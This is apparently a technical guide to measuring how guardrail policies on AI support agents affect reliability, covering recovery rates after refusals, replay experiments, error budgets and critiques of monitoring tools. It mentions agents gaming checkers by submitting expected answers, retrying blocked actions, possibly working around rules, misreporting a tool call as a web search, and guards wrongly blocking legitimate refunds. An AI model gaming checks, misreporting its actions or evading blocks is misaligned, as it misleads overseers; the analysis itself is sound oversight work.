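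The opposite error occurred on one of the 7 impossible tasks, which asked agents to count the tokens in a dataset that the policy blocked them from downloading. Thirteen runs still passed because they submitted the expected number, which was all the checker looked for. Similarly, a support agent that closes a ticket as "refunded" after a refusal could pass a test that checked only the ticket's status.

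### What agents do after a refusal

The agents in *Permission Denied* retried far more after some kinds of refusal than after others. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 675 hit a block. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials, those that hit the privilege limit averaged 1.4 privilege denials, and those that hit the file restriction recorded exactly one file denial.

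The researchers roughly estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Some of these were automatic retries by package installers, not decisions by the model. Errors that looked final, such as those from a read-only folder, led to no repeat attempts.

A policy replay misses the retries that follow a denial, so it can undercount denials in live use. If 62% of live denials are repeats, replaying a record with one attempt per destination would count only 38 of every 100 denials. The replay's count may be close to the real one when a refusal looks final, because the agent has less reason to retry.

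Retries also use up time, which can turn a recoverable block into a failed session. On the 82 tasks that had a solution, the share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% without restrictions to 16.4% under the strict setting. Wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Early stops hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, so the agents mostly kept working and failed later. A support agent could fail in the same way if it has a step limit or an impatient customer.

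Comparing runs with and without a block does not reliably estimate the block's effect. On the 32 tasks that needed another route, runs without a block passed 66.2% of the time and runs with one passed 46.7%, a gap of 19.5 points, but the researchers warn that these are "diagnostic associations, not causes". Harder tasks produce more blocks and more failures, and when an agent foresees a restriction and never tests it, the record shows no denial.

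The totals support that warning. About 52% of the runs on those tasks had a block, so if blocks had caused the whole gap between blocked and unblocked runs, they would have lowered overall success by about 10 points. Success actually fell by 15.8 points. The two figures come from slightly different sets of runs and needn't match exactly, but the gap was clearly a poor estimate of how much the policy lowered success.

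### Recovery rates in TACT-Bench

*TACT-Bench* seems to provide the number that the recovery-rate rule needs. It ran six models as support agents for a simulated shop, with two guards checking every call that would change something. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the call's arguments and the shop's data. Policy-Guard uses a language model that also reads the conversation. When a guard blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested next step, and the conversation continues.

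| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Checked calls blocked | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| Conversations with a block | 109 | 512 |
| Of those, attacks | 77 | 205 |
| Of those, harmless | 32 | 307 |
| Conversations with a block that still reached the safe state | 91.7% | 64.6% |

(Some of the conversation counts follow from the published percentages.)

Neither rate in the bottom row describes recovery in ordinary work. Of the 109 conversations in which Tool-Guard blocked a call, 77 were attacks, in which a simulated customer tried to talk the agent into something forbidden. The safe state is often easy to reach in these attacks. In 9 of the 17 attack scenarios, the agent only has to leave the shop's data unchanged. In the other 8, the simulated customer is told to eventually give up and accept a permitted alternative, which a real customer who is owed $620 may be less willing to do.

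The 32 harmless conversations don't help much either, because the only calls Tool-Guard blocked in them were ones the task didn't authorise. The 91.7% therefore includes no case in which the guard stopped a legitimate action. In the invented example, the new limit would block a refund the shop owed in 105 of the 130 sessions.

Policy-Guard blocked some legitimate actions, and the outcome depended on whether the agent could meet its requirements. In harmless conversations, it blocked 175 authorised calls that later went through once the agent had completed a missing step, such as getting the customer's confirmation. It never approved 147 other authorised calls. These occurred in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed.

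In one of these, the shop had already approved a refund without a return. The agent checked the approval, read the details back to the customer and got a clear yes. Policy-Guard blocked the refund three times because it required further proof that the claim review was complete, although the approval on file was the shop's record of that completed review. The agent then transferred the customer to a person, and the benchmark counted the conversation as a failure.

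The recovery rate of 1 in 101 is low partly because the scoring is strict. The shop's data must end up exactly as expected, and handing the customer to a person counts as a failure in a harmless task, though a real shop might count a prompt handover as a success. Some of the 100 failures would probably have happened without the guard, since failures across all harmless conversations rose by only 83, from 91 without a guard to 174 with Policy-Guard.

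### Retry limits

The recovery rate also depends on how many attempts the operator allows. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a guard on an agent that operates a desktop computer. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives feedback and may propose another. If the guard rejects the first proposal and two retries from the same state, the run ends and counts as unsuccessful.

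This happened in 2 of 45 runs (4.4%). One of the two had ended unsafely without the guard, so stopping it was an improvement. The other had been a safe success, so the guard and the retry limit together prevented a task from being completed. The overall rate of safe success doesn't reveal this loss, because the guard also turned one unsafe run into a safe success and the rate stayed at 62.2%.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures and guardrails, describes a similar design with an adjustable retry limit. When the agent has used up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. The same agent behaviour could therefore lead to failure under one design and a satisfied customer under the other. A recovery rate is meaningful only together with the retry limit and the way the operator counts handovers.

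A very low limit can also prevent recoveries. Under stop-on-block, the agent could not have retried any of the 175 authorised calls that Policy-Guard eventually let through. But a higher limit gives the agent more chances to find a way around the rule.

### Applying a rate to the support agent

With r as the recovery rate, the estimate for the invented example is

failed sessions = 60 + 130 × (1 − r)

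The two rates from *TACT-Bench* give very different answers:

| Recovery rate | Calculation | Invented failures |
|---|---|---|
| 91.7% | 60 + 130 × 0.083 | About 71 |
| 64.6% | 60 + 130 × 0.354 | About 106 |

The objective permits 100 failures, so whether the refund limit appears to meet it depends entirely on which borrowed rate is used. Neither rate comes from blocks like those in the example, so both results illustrate the calculation and shouldn't serve as forecasts.

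It is better to divide the blocked sessions into groups that should recover for the same reasons:

failed sessions = 60 + n₁ × (1 − r₁) + n₂ × (1 − r₂) + …

Here each n is the number of previously successful sessions in a group, and each r is that group's recovery rate. The reviewers' labels already provide two groups, the 25 sessions in which the limit rightly blocked a refund and the 105 in which it wrongly blocked one. For the 25, Tool-Guard's 91.7% is at least a rate for blocks on calls that deserved it. For the 105, the closest match may be the authorised calls that Policy-Guard never approved, because a fixed limit doesn't give way when the customer confirms. With a recovery rate of 1 in 101 for that group:

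60 + 25 × 0.083 + 105 × 0.99 ≈ 166

That is more than twice the lowest estimate, though it is pessimistic for a shop with a working staff queue, since the benchmark counted handovers as failures. It still shows how a single average can mislead, because most of the blocks behind the 91.7% were on calls that should never have gone through, and an agent recovers from those easily.

The sessions in each group should share both the rule and the type of task, because both affect the agent's options. A rule that requires a confirmation allows the call once the agent has asked, while a cap on refunds blocks the same call every time. Under that cap, a customer returning three items might accept three separate refunds, each within the limit, but this wouldn't work for a customer returning one expensive machine.

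The rate also varies with the model. Across six models, an average of 64.6% of the conversations that Policy-Guard interrupted reached the safe state, compared with 41.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The lower figure doesn't show that Opus is worse at recovering, because Policy-Guard uses the same model as the agent it guards, so changing the model also changes the checker and the mix of blocked conversations.

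The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests guardrails verified with the proof assistant Lean, compared a bare denial with one that gave the agent feedback. With feedback, the share of denied actions that the agent repaired and successfully resubmitted rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated mistakes less often. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

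The 5.5% and 9.1% rates don't fit the formula because they measure repaired actions, not the share of blocked sessions that end acceptably. An agent can abandon a denied action and still finish the task, or repair the action and fail later. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) measured how often agents fail after recovering in a related setting, where they strayed from the correct path without any policy blocking them. Of the 1,301 runs that returned to the path after every deviation, only 408 (31%) completed the task.

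If the live policy already blocks something similar, such as refunds above $2,000, the operator's own log is the best source of rates. Those sessions would involve the same agent, refusal message and staff queue, so they are a much closer comparison than a benchmark of simulated fraudsters.

Dividing sessions into groups leaves fewer cases in each. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, Tool-Guard interrupted only three conversations, and all three reached the safe state. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 37%. For a group that small, the operator should use the whole range from 37% to 100% when estimating how many sessions would fail.

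## Re-running the agent from the point of the block

If a log contains too few refusals, the operator can produce more by restarting each blocked session just before its first block, as *agent-risk* did.

For the $620 refund at step 6 of the invented session s-04417, this re-execution has five steps:

1. Restore the agent's conversation and the shop's data as they stood just before step 6.
2. Leave the refund unpaid and return the message that the new gate would send.
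3. Let the same model, with the same prompt and settings, continue with tools that can't move real money.
4. Go back to the restored state and repeat, because the agent may respond differently each time.
5. Score every ending by the operator's own definition of a good session.

The model calls may cost less than expected, because each continuation starts partway through a session. The 6,258 continuations in *ReplayRCA* took 39,451 agent steps, or about 6.3 each. At that length, running five continuations with the refusal and five without it for each of the 150 invented sessions would take about 9,500 steps. Long sessions with a large model cost far more. *ReplayRCA* used small models and estimates that a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much compute per intervention. For a short support session, building the tools for step 3 is probably the bigger expense.

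### Restoring the session

*ReplayRCA* rebuilds a session by executing its recorded actions again. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system for debugging teams of agents. SymTrace reuses the recorded results instead. It restarts the agent software and intercepts each request to a model or tool. If the request matches the next one in the record, SymTrace returns the recorded result. If it doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace switches to live calls. The agents then have the same history as before, but the operator still has to restore any outside data, such as the shop's order database.

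Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs of web tasks. Restarting from the beginning reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts, while SymTrace, which reuses recorded events, reproduced it in 80.78%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse only two or three events, and about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. Holding the history fixed therefore matters most when the block comes late in a session.

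Some replay tools can't start in the middle of a session. Kitaru, ZenML's tool for re-running agent sessions, runs the whole agent from the start, according to *Replay a failure and fork it*. The model makes its early decisions again and may never propose the $620 refund, in which case the run doesn't test the refusal. Shadow, another testing tool, has a function that keeps the recorded turns up to a chosen point and runs the agent live from there, according to its documentation, *Sandboxed deterministic replay*.

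A saved snapshot of the environment is faster to restore, but it may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random, then continued from each snapshot with a fixed program instead of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided which calls would fail, and saving that position removed every difference.

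An operator should therefore compare restored sessions with the originals, since copies can all share the same mistake. They don't have to match exactly. None of the differences that Pakhomov and Nijkamp found changed a run's final score, and to measure a recovery rate, an operator only needs restored sessions to turn out like the originals on average.

The date can also affect a replay. If a tool calculates a 30-day return window from today's date, the customer will have missed it when the session is restored six weeks later. Shadow can prevent this by fixing the clock at a chosen moment. Outside services are harder to keep constant. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original run normally but rejected the replay for sending too many requests.

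### The control run

A session that succeeded once may fail when it is re-run, even if nothing has changed. Luan and colleagues re-ran 54 successful runs from the beginning, three times each, with the same configuration and the temperature at zero. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once. If an operator had added a refusal to those runs and seen about half of them fail, they could easily have blamed the refusal.

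A failed run can also succeed by chance when it is repeated. When Luan and colleagues gave the 536 failed runs up to three fresh attempts without any guidance, 6.90% of them (37 runs) succeeded. On a question about how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, the agents never found the data, but in one rerun the agent guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the checker accepted it. *ReplayRCA* cites the 6.90% as a reason to separate real repairs from lucky ones. The figure comes from hard web tasks restarted from the beginning, so it isn't a general rate of luck. In *ReplayRCA*'s own failed runs, 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted the agent at a random step and repeated its original action.

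The operator therefore needs a control, which restarts the same session at the same step but lets the refund through. Everything else, including the simulated tools, stays the same as in the run with the refusal. Then

loss from the block = success rate in the control − success rate after the refusal

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for this kind of experiment. An operator would insert a refusal using the operation that replaces a tool's result. Shah's baseline asks the unchanged model to make the decision at that step again, but keeping the recorded decision is better for testing a gate. If the model decided again, it might choose a $450 refund, which the limit allows, and the comparison would then mix the agent's choice with the gate's effect. Shah also reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions.

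The control can also reveal a faulty simulation. In the invented log, 130 of the 150 sessions with a new block originally succeeded, or 87%. If the operator re-runs all 150 without the block, about 87% should succeed. If only 60% do, the simulated tools are probably breaking sessions, and the results after a refusal are suspect too.

This check works only if the operator includes the 20 sessions that failed. The other 130 were grouped together because they succeeded, so some will fail on a second run by chance. Re-running the 20 also replaces the earlier assumption that they would all fail again.

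ZenML advises users to reproduce each session unchanged first and to stop if the result differs. This is sensible when debugging one session, but it biases a recovery rate by removing the sessions in which the agent is least reliable. *ReplayRCA* filtered its runs this way to get stable test items, keeping a recorded success only if the agent succeeded again in at least four of five restarts. This removed 24 of the 65 recorded successes. An operator has to keep such sessions, because next month's traffic will contain similar ones.

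OpenAI has used the same kind of control on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the new replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5.

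The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers predicted that the model would pass off a calculation in its browser tool as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in production, any large difference had to come from the test setup. Without the setup errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show whether a whole session would recover from a refusal.

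### Tool results that nobody recorded

After the refusal in s-04417, the agent might call `request_staff_refund`, which it never used in the original session. The log has no result for that call, so the operator has to get one elsewhere.

#### Stored responses

The simplest method is to answer the agent's calls from recordings. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each tool result by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which records all the agent's outside traffic through a proxy and answers from that recording during a replay, with outbound network access cut off. All 250 test replays were faithful, and replaying reduced the median time per step by 98.3%.

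That result applies to runs that follow the recorded path, but a block takes the agent off that path. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for keeping evidence of agent runs, claims deterministic replay only when stored replies replace the live model. An operator can use stored replies to replay a session up to the block, but needs the model's live response from there.

When a call has no stored match, Kitaru can stop the replay, search a wider set of recorded sessions, return a prepared answer or return an error. Shadow can also return the result of the most similar recorded call. Each choice affects the recovery rate:

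| Response to an unmatched call | Likely effect on the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Stop and drop the session | Unclear, because it removes the sessions in which the agent tried something new |
| Return an error | Too low if the real tool would have worked |
| Return a prepared success | Too high if the real tool might have refused |
| Return the most similar result | Either way, because the result may describe a different action |

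Shadow's similarity measure compares argument names, not their values. If the agent offered a $450 refund after the refusal, the closest match would be the recorded $620 refund, and the agent would read that $620 had been refunded.

A stored result can be wrong even when the new call exactly matches a recorded one. Suppose the original agent looked up the order again after paying the refund. If the re-run agent makes the same lookup after the policy blocks the refund, the stored result may show the order as already refunded. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends resetting simulated data between attempts, along with an explicit rule for unmatched calls.

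#### A sandboxed copy of the system

A sandbox runs the shop's real software on a copy of its data. It can answer calls that nobody recorded, and its answers reflect what the agent has already done. The operator has to maintain the copy and restore it to the right moment for every session.

The bias comes from whatever the copy lacks. Shadow's sandbox runs the operator's own tool code but blocks network connections and returns an error. A tool that contacts an outside payment company would always fail there, making recovery look rarer than it is. A copy without staff also biases the result, because nobody pays the refunds in the queue. The operator could run such sessions twice, once with staff approving the refund and once with no answer, and report both recovery rates.

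#### A model that imitates the tool

A language model can generate a plausible result for any tool call without a copy of the system. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated personal apps, compared simulated tools with the real ones. Its baseline simulator scored 53.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It often rejected valid calls because of restrictions it had made up, and it returned generic error messages. An agent using that simulator would recover from a block less often than it would with the real tools. With a simulator that confirmed every request, it would recover more often than in reality.

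Williams and colleagues got much better results by letting the simulator consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. They used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. When another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time if the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% if it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

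Realism after a refusal is probably lower than that. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this same test, and they note that the original session helps less when the new one takes a substantially different path, which a refusal often causes.

#### Simulated customers

Re-running a support agent also requires someone to answer it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start than the people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites this work as evidence of an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates.

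The control doesn't remove this bias. In the control run, the customer gets the $620 and has little to complain about, so a simulated customer may behave much like a real one. But after a refusal, a real customer may argue or leave when a simulated one would agree to wait for staff, and the loss from the block will then look too small.

### Measuring the effect of one changed action

*ReplayRCA* tests whether a model can read a failed run and repair it by changing one action. The original agent continues from that step five times after the replacement action and five times after its own original action, a control the researchers call a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

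The 62 failed runs came from a simulated back office for an online shop and averaged 66 steps. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. One action can clearly change how a session ends, and a sample of this size is enough to detect an effect that large.

One run shows why the control has to start at the same step. The agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about late-delivery refunds, and the models suggested different corrections:

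| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (typical result) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The change at step 42 did harm, because the agent often succeeded from there without help. Using the control from step 43 instead would have hidden most of that harm. Each control had only five continuations, so some of the difference between the two may be due to chance.

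These experiments replace one action with another, whereas a gate blocks an action and leaves the agent to find an alternative. In another *ReplayRCA* experiment, five supervising models watched runs live and could replace one irreversible action in each. On 25 runs that were heading for success, their interventions changed the average success rate by less than one point. The supervisors mostly issued their own refund or email in place of the agent's, so the work still got done, and the result doesn't show that wrong blocks are harmless.

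*StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-part version to train a system that monitors data-analysis agents. It inserts an error into a clean run, executes the altered run to check that the error does damage, and then executes a repair. Errors that prove harmless become examples of when not to intervene. An operator could similarly add a third run, with a refusal message that points the agent to the staff queue. If recovery improves, the operator could change the message and keep the limit.

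### Choosing which sessions to re-run

If the operator can't afford to re-run every blocked session, they should re-run a random sample. Picking the sessions easiest to restore would favour short ones with few outside services. If the operator can't restore a sampled session, they should still count it as undecided.

Adding sessions usually helps more than repeating each one more times. In *ReplayRCA*, using one continuation per run instead of five changed a model's score by 3.2 points on average, while having only 62 runs left an uncertainty of about 10 points in either direction. *ReplayRCA* estimates that distinguishing two models 10 points apart would take about 84 runs.

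If the operator does repeat a session, the session's score should be the average of the attempts. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, gives a step full marks if any of several replacements leads to success. That works for finding a possible repair but would greatly inflate a recovery rate, because a real customer gets only one attempt. An agent that recovers 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

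The operator should sample each rule separately, since recovery depends on the rule. The invented refund limit is a single rule, so the reviewers' labels can define the groups instead. Suppose the operator re-runs 60 of the 150 sessions once each with the refusal and gets these invented results:

| Group | Sessions | Re-run | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly blocked | 30 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
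| Wrongly blocked | 120 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 45% to 74% |

The table uses Wilson intervals, as Shah and Luan and colleagues do, since the samples are small. To combine the groups, the operator weights each rate by the group's share of the 150 sessions:

recovery rate = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Simply dividing 42 recoveries by 60 sessions would give 70%, because the sample contains too many rightly blocked sessions. The standard error of the weighted rate is

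√(0.2² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.8² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.063

which gives an approximate 95% interval from 54% to 78%.

The objective allows at most 60 of these 150 sessions to fail, so the recovery rate has to be at least 60%. The interval includes 60%, so this sample doesn't show whether the policy meets the objective. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the wrongly blocked group, so the operator should re-run the other 80 sessions in that group first. If the recovery rate stayed the same, the interval would shrink to about 7.5 points on either side, and 60% would still be just inside it.

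## Working out the error-budget cost

The operator can now compare the forecasts of failed sessions with the number of failures the objective permits:

error budget = (1 − objective) × number of sessions

burn rate = forecast failures / error budget for the same period

In the invented example, the live policy used 60 of the 100 permitted failures, so its burn rate was 0.6. If failures arrive at a steady pace, the budget lasts 30 days divided by the burn rate.

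| Invented case | Failures | Burn rate | Budget after 30 days | Day it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live policy | 60 | 0.60 | 40 left | None |
| Refund limit, 91.7% recover | 71 | 0.71 | 29 left | None |
| Refund limit, 64.6% recover | 106 | 1.06 | 6 over | About 28 |
| Refund limit, separate rates for right and wrong blocks | 166 | 1.66 | 66 over | About 18 |
| Refund limit, none recover | 190 | 1.90 | 90 over | About 16 |

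The 71, 106 and 166 rest on borrowed recovery rates and only illustrate the calculation.

The failures and the budget have to cover the same period. If ten days of logs give a forecast of 40 failures, and the budget for those ten days is 33, the burn rate is 40 / 33, or about 1.2. Dividing by the whole month's budget of 100 would give 0.4, making a rule that exceeds the budget appear to be within it.

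A rule introduced halfway through a month can also appear to use less of the error budget than it would in a full month. In the invented example, there would be 30 failures under the live policy in the first 15 days. The refund limit, at 106 failures a month, would add 53 in the next 15. The month would end within the budget, with 83 failures, but every full month after it would exceed the budget.

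Exceeding the error budget changes nothing unless the organisation has agreed how to respond. Google says organisations should commit in writing to using the budget for decisions, or the objective becomes just another reported metric. Microsoft's draft specification for agents lets the software send an alert, freeze deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. None of these usual responses helps when the failures come from a safety rule that is too strict, and a freeze could delay the fix. The operator should decide beforehand whether to raise the refund limit or add staff to the refund queue if the rule exceeds its budget.

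### The break-even recovery rate

The operator can also run the calculation backwards and ask how many sessions would have to recover for the refund limit to fit the budget. With r as the recovery rate among the 130 invented sessions that had succeeded:

60 + 130 × (1 − r) = 100

1 − r = 40 / 130

r ≈ 0.69

In general:

break-even rate = 1 − (budget − existing failures) / successful sessions with a new block

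So 90 of those 130 sessions, or about 69%, must still reach an acceptable result. The 60% threshold for the re-run sample is the same requirement, because that sample came from all 150 sessions with a new block, including the 20 that had failed, and 90 is 60% of 150.

The break-even rate is more useful to a decision-maker than a single forecast. A forecast of 71 or 106 failures combines reliable counts with an uncertain recovery rate, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The break-even rate is calculated from the objective, the log and the replay, so new evidence about recovery doesn't change it. A manager who has never heard of policy replay can ask the support team whether seven in ten of these customers would still get a good result after a refusal.

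It also shows how much a milder rule would help. If a higher refund limit blocked 80 successful sessions instead of 130, the break-even rate would fall to 50%. At 40 sessions or fewer, it would be zero, so the operator wouldn't need to know anything about recovery.

If failures are independent, an operator that exactly met the break-even rate, with an expected count of 100 failures a month, would still exceed the budget in nearly half of all months. To stay within it in 19 months out of 20, the operator would need an expected count of about 85, which requires a recovery rate of about 81%. If failures cluster, for instance around a faulty product, the recovery rate has to be higher.

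### What counts as a failure

If the operator counts a correct refusal as a good result, the 25 sessions with refunds the shop didn't owe no longer count as failures, and the worst case falls from 190 to 165.

The change also affects the break-even rate, because only 105 sessions now need to recover:

60 + 105 × (1 − r) = 100

r ≈ 0.62

This is enough to reverse a decision. With a recovery rate of 64.6%, the forecast was 106 failures and the limit didn't fit the budget. Without the 25 sessions, the same rate gives about 97 failures, so the limit fits, even though the agent and the customers behave the same way.

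The operator should apply the same definition of a bad session to the live policy. If paying an undue refund makes a session bad, the live policy failed in 85 sessions, not 60, and had only 15 failures left in its error budget. The worst case under the refund limit is still 165, but the limit adds 80 failures instead of 105. The count of 85 is probably too low, because the reviewers read only the sessions with a new block, and the agent may have paid smaller undue refunds in other sessions.

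Sometimes a programmer has already settled the definition without anyone discussing it. The sample pipeline in Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Reliability Engineering* checks each task's expected cost and looks for signs that the agent has gone rogue. If either check stops the task, the code returns before recording a good or bad event, so a check that turned away half of all requests would use none of the error budget. Once a task runs, the code counts it as good unless the program raises an error. If a support agent hit the refund limit, apologised and ended the conversation, the task would therefore count as good, and the limit would also use none of the budget.

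### Delays and approvals

A rule that asks a person to approve large refunds may take a lot of staff time without causing any failures. In the invented example, the 240 newly blocked calls would become approval requests. At five minutes each, also an invented figure, they would take 20 hours of work a month. If staff approved every request, the error budget would not change, even if some customers waited until the next morning for their money.

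The operator can set a separate objective for time. For example, 98% of sessions might have to finish within an hour, which allows 200 slow ones. If all 150 sessions with a large refund waited overnight, they would use three quarters of that allowance. A percentile could hide the delay. Microsoft's default measure of response time uses the 95th percentile, which, applied to whole sessions, would barely change if 1.5% of them became much slower. The operator also needs a cutoff, such as 24 hours, after which an unanswered request counts as a failed session.

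*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes counting manual oversight as toil, the reliability engineering term for repetitive manual work, and setting targets to reduce it. That would make the 20 hours visible. But staff can meet such a target by approving requests without reading them, so the target is safe only if someone also checks the quality of approvals, as the paper recommends.

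Telukunta and colleagues also argue that oversight has to cope with the busiest moment, not just the average. In the invented example, 240 requests a month is eight a day, which one person could handle between other tasks. If a product recall brought 60 in one afternoon, the last customer would wait five hours.

### Prevented actions in Agent SRE

*Agent SRE* is a software package for running agents against objectives and error budgets. It is part of an open-source toolkit that Microsoft (2026) released as separate packages, so a team can start with the gate and add the reliability tools later. According to its documentation, "every violation counts against error budget".

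The draft specification sets a target of 100% for policy compliance and defines a counter for violations, but it never defines a violation, so it is unclear whether violations the gate prevented count. Agent SRE's *Integration Guide* shows how to record a compliant check after the gate has allowed an action, but it has no example of a refusal.

The gate's design suggests that a single count of violations could easily mix harm that happened with harm the gate prevented. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* describes a single point that all governed actions pass through, which returns allow or deny. When the gate works as intended, it stops the violations it detects, but a harmful action it misses looks like ordinary compliant work. Some settings let a detected violation go ahead. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, explains that when an agent departs from its declared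 plan, the toolkit can deny the action, allow it with an alert, or only log it.

If every refusal counts as a violation, a stricter policy looks less safe the more it prevents. Here is the invented example, assuming that the live policy refused nothing and that the agent doesn't retry after a block:

| Invented measure | Live policy | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls, counted as violations | 0 | 240 |
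| Calls counted as compliant | 100% | 99.7% |
| Sessions with an undue refund above the limit | 30 | 0 |

The refund limit would have stopped undue refunds that were paid in 30 sessions under the live policy. But counting violations gives the live policy a perfect score and puts the refund limit below the 100% target. A lower limit would score even worse, and deleting every rule would give perfect compliance.

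The automatic responses would make this worse. Microsoft's specification treats a policy violation as an incident of the highest severity, which pages someone immediately. With 240 refusals a month, someone could be paged eight times a day, though the software merges some repeats. In a sample rollout of a new agent version, any violation triggers a rollback, so one correct block could undo the release.

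Refusals are still worth counting, but separately from violations that the agent carried out. A sudden rise in refusals may mean that someone is attacking the agent or that a new prompt has confused it. The count of violations carried out has to come from audits or customer complaints, because the gate didn't detect most of them.

#### The burn-rate formula

The arithmetic in Agent SRE's documents also needs checking. In one of the specification's examples, 5 of 100 tasks fail in an hour against a 99.5% success objective. The usual calculation gives a burn rate of 0.05 / 0.005 = 10. The specification first divides 0.005 by the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days and gets a burn rate of about 26 million. The default alerts fire at burn rates of 2 and 10, so almost any failure would set off both under this formula.

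The rule for an exhausted budget compares the number of failed tasks with a total expressed as a fraction, such as 0.005, so a single failure exhausts the budget however many tasks succeed. The tutorial's sample output has the same mismatch, with 5.0 consumed out of 0.005, but it still shows the budget as not exhausted.

Agent SRE is a public preview and the specification is a draft, so the software may not behave as described. An operator should test it on figures with a known answer before relying on its alerts. For example, 60 failures in 10,000 sessions with a 99% objective should give a burn rate of 0.6.

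#### The what-if feature

Agent SRE's documentation lists "what-if analysis" as a feature of its replay engine but doesn't explain what the feature computes. The name suggests a tool for testing a candidate policy. The specification's three sections on replay cover recording a session, comparing a replayed session with a reference, and reconstructing work that several agents shared. None of them mentions what-if analysis or describes a way to apply a different policy to old sessions and forecast the failures.

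The comparison with a reference session could still be useful. It reports differences in the final output, the sequence of tool calls, the cost and the time taken. If an operator kept a session with a $620 refund as a reference and re-ran it under a $500 limit, the software should report a changed sequence of tool calls. This would show that the policy affected this session, but someone would still have to judge whether the new result was acceptable and estimate how many other sessions would change in the same way.

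### Tying autonomy to the budget

Telukunta and colleagues want the error budget to control how much an agent may do without a person. CASE stands for control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations, the four disciplines that the paper draws on, and the budget belongs to the last of them. The central rule is

permitted autonomy = g(remaining budget)

where g can be any function that never falls as the remaining budget rises. While plenty of budget remains, the operator gives the agent more freedom. As the budget shrinks, more decisions go to people, and once it is gone, the agent gets no new freedoms. This gives the budget far more power than it has in the Google risk check that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, where it is only one input.

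This proposal is untested. The paper's three studies classify reported agent failures, existing tools and public deployments. None compares agents whose autonomy depends on a budget with agents whose autonomy doesn't. The general rule for g also doesn't specify how much freedom an operator should withdraw at a given level.

The budget in CASE also counts decisions rather than sessions. In the invented example, a 99% objective over 80,000 tool calls would allow 800 bad decisions, which could fall in 800 different sessions, or 8% of the total. An operator who adopts the formula therefore has to set a new objective for decisions instead of reusing the 99%.

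A larger problem appears when the policy itself causes the failures. Restricting an agent should help if it fails because it has too much freedom. But suppose the refund limit uses up the budget by blocking refunds that the shop owes. CASE would then restrict the agent further, perhaps with a lower limit, which would block more legitimate refunds and use the budget faster. Sending the extra cases to people breaks this loop only if enough people are available to handle them. The operator needs to know what caused the failures, and the remaining budget alone doesn't show that.

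### One budget or two

CASE counts policy breaches, invented facts and cost overruns against the same error budget as ordinary failures. Agent SRE's *Integration Guide* also uses one budget for task success and policy compliance. It sets that budget at 1%, although its 95% target for task success would separately allow 5% of tasks to fail, and its 100% target for compliance would allow no breaches.

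A shared budget gives managers a single number, which is easier to agree on, and stops a team from improving one score by moving failures into another. It also makes people who care about safety and people who care about finished work discuss the same trade-off. A shared budget works well when the failures are about equally harmful. For example, a customer who is owed $620 and gets nothing is in much the same position whether the cause was a software error or the refund limit.

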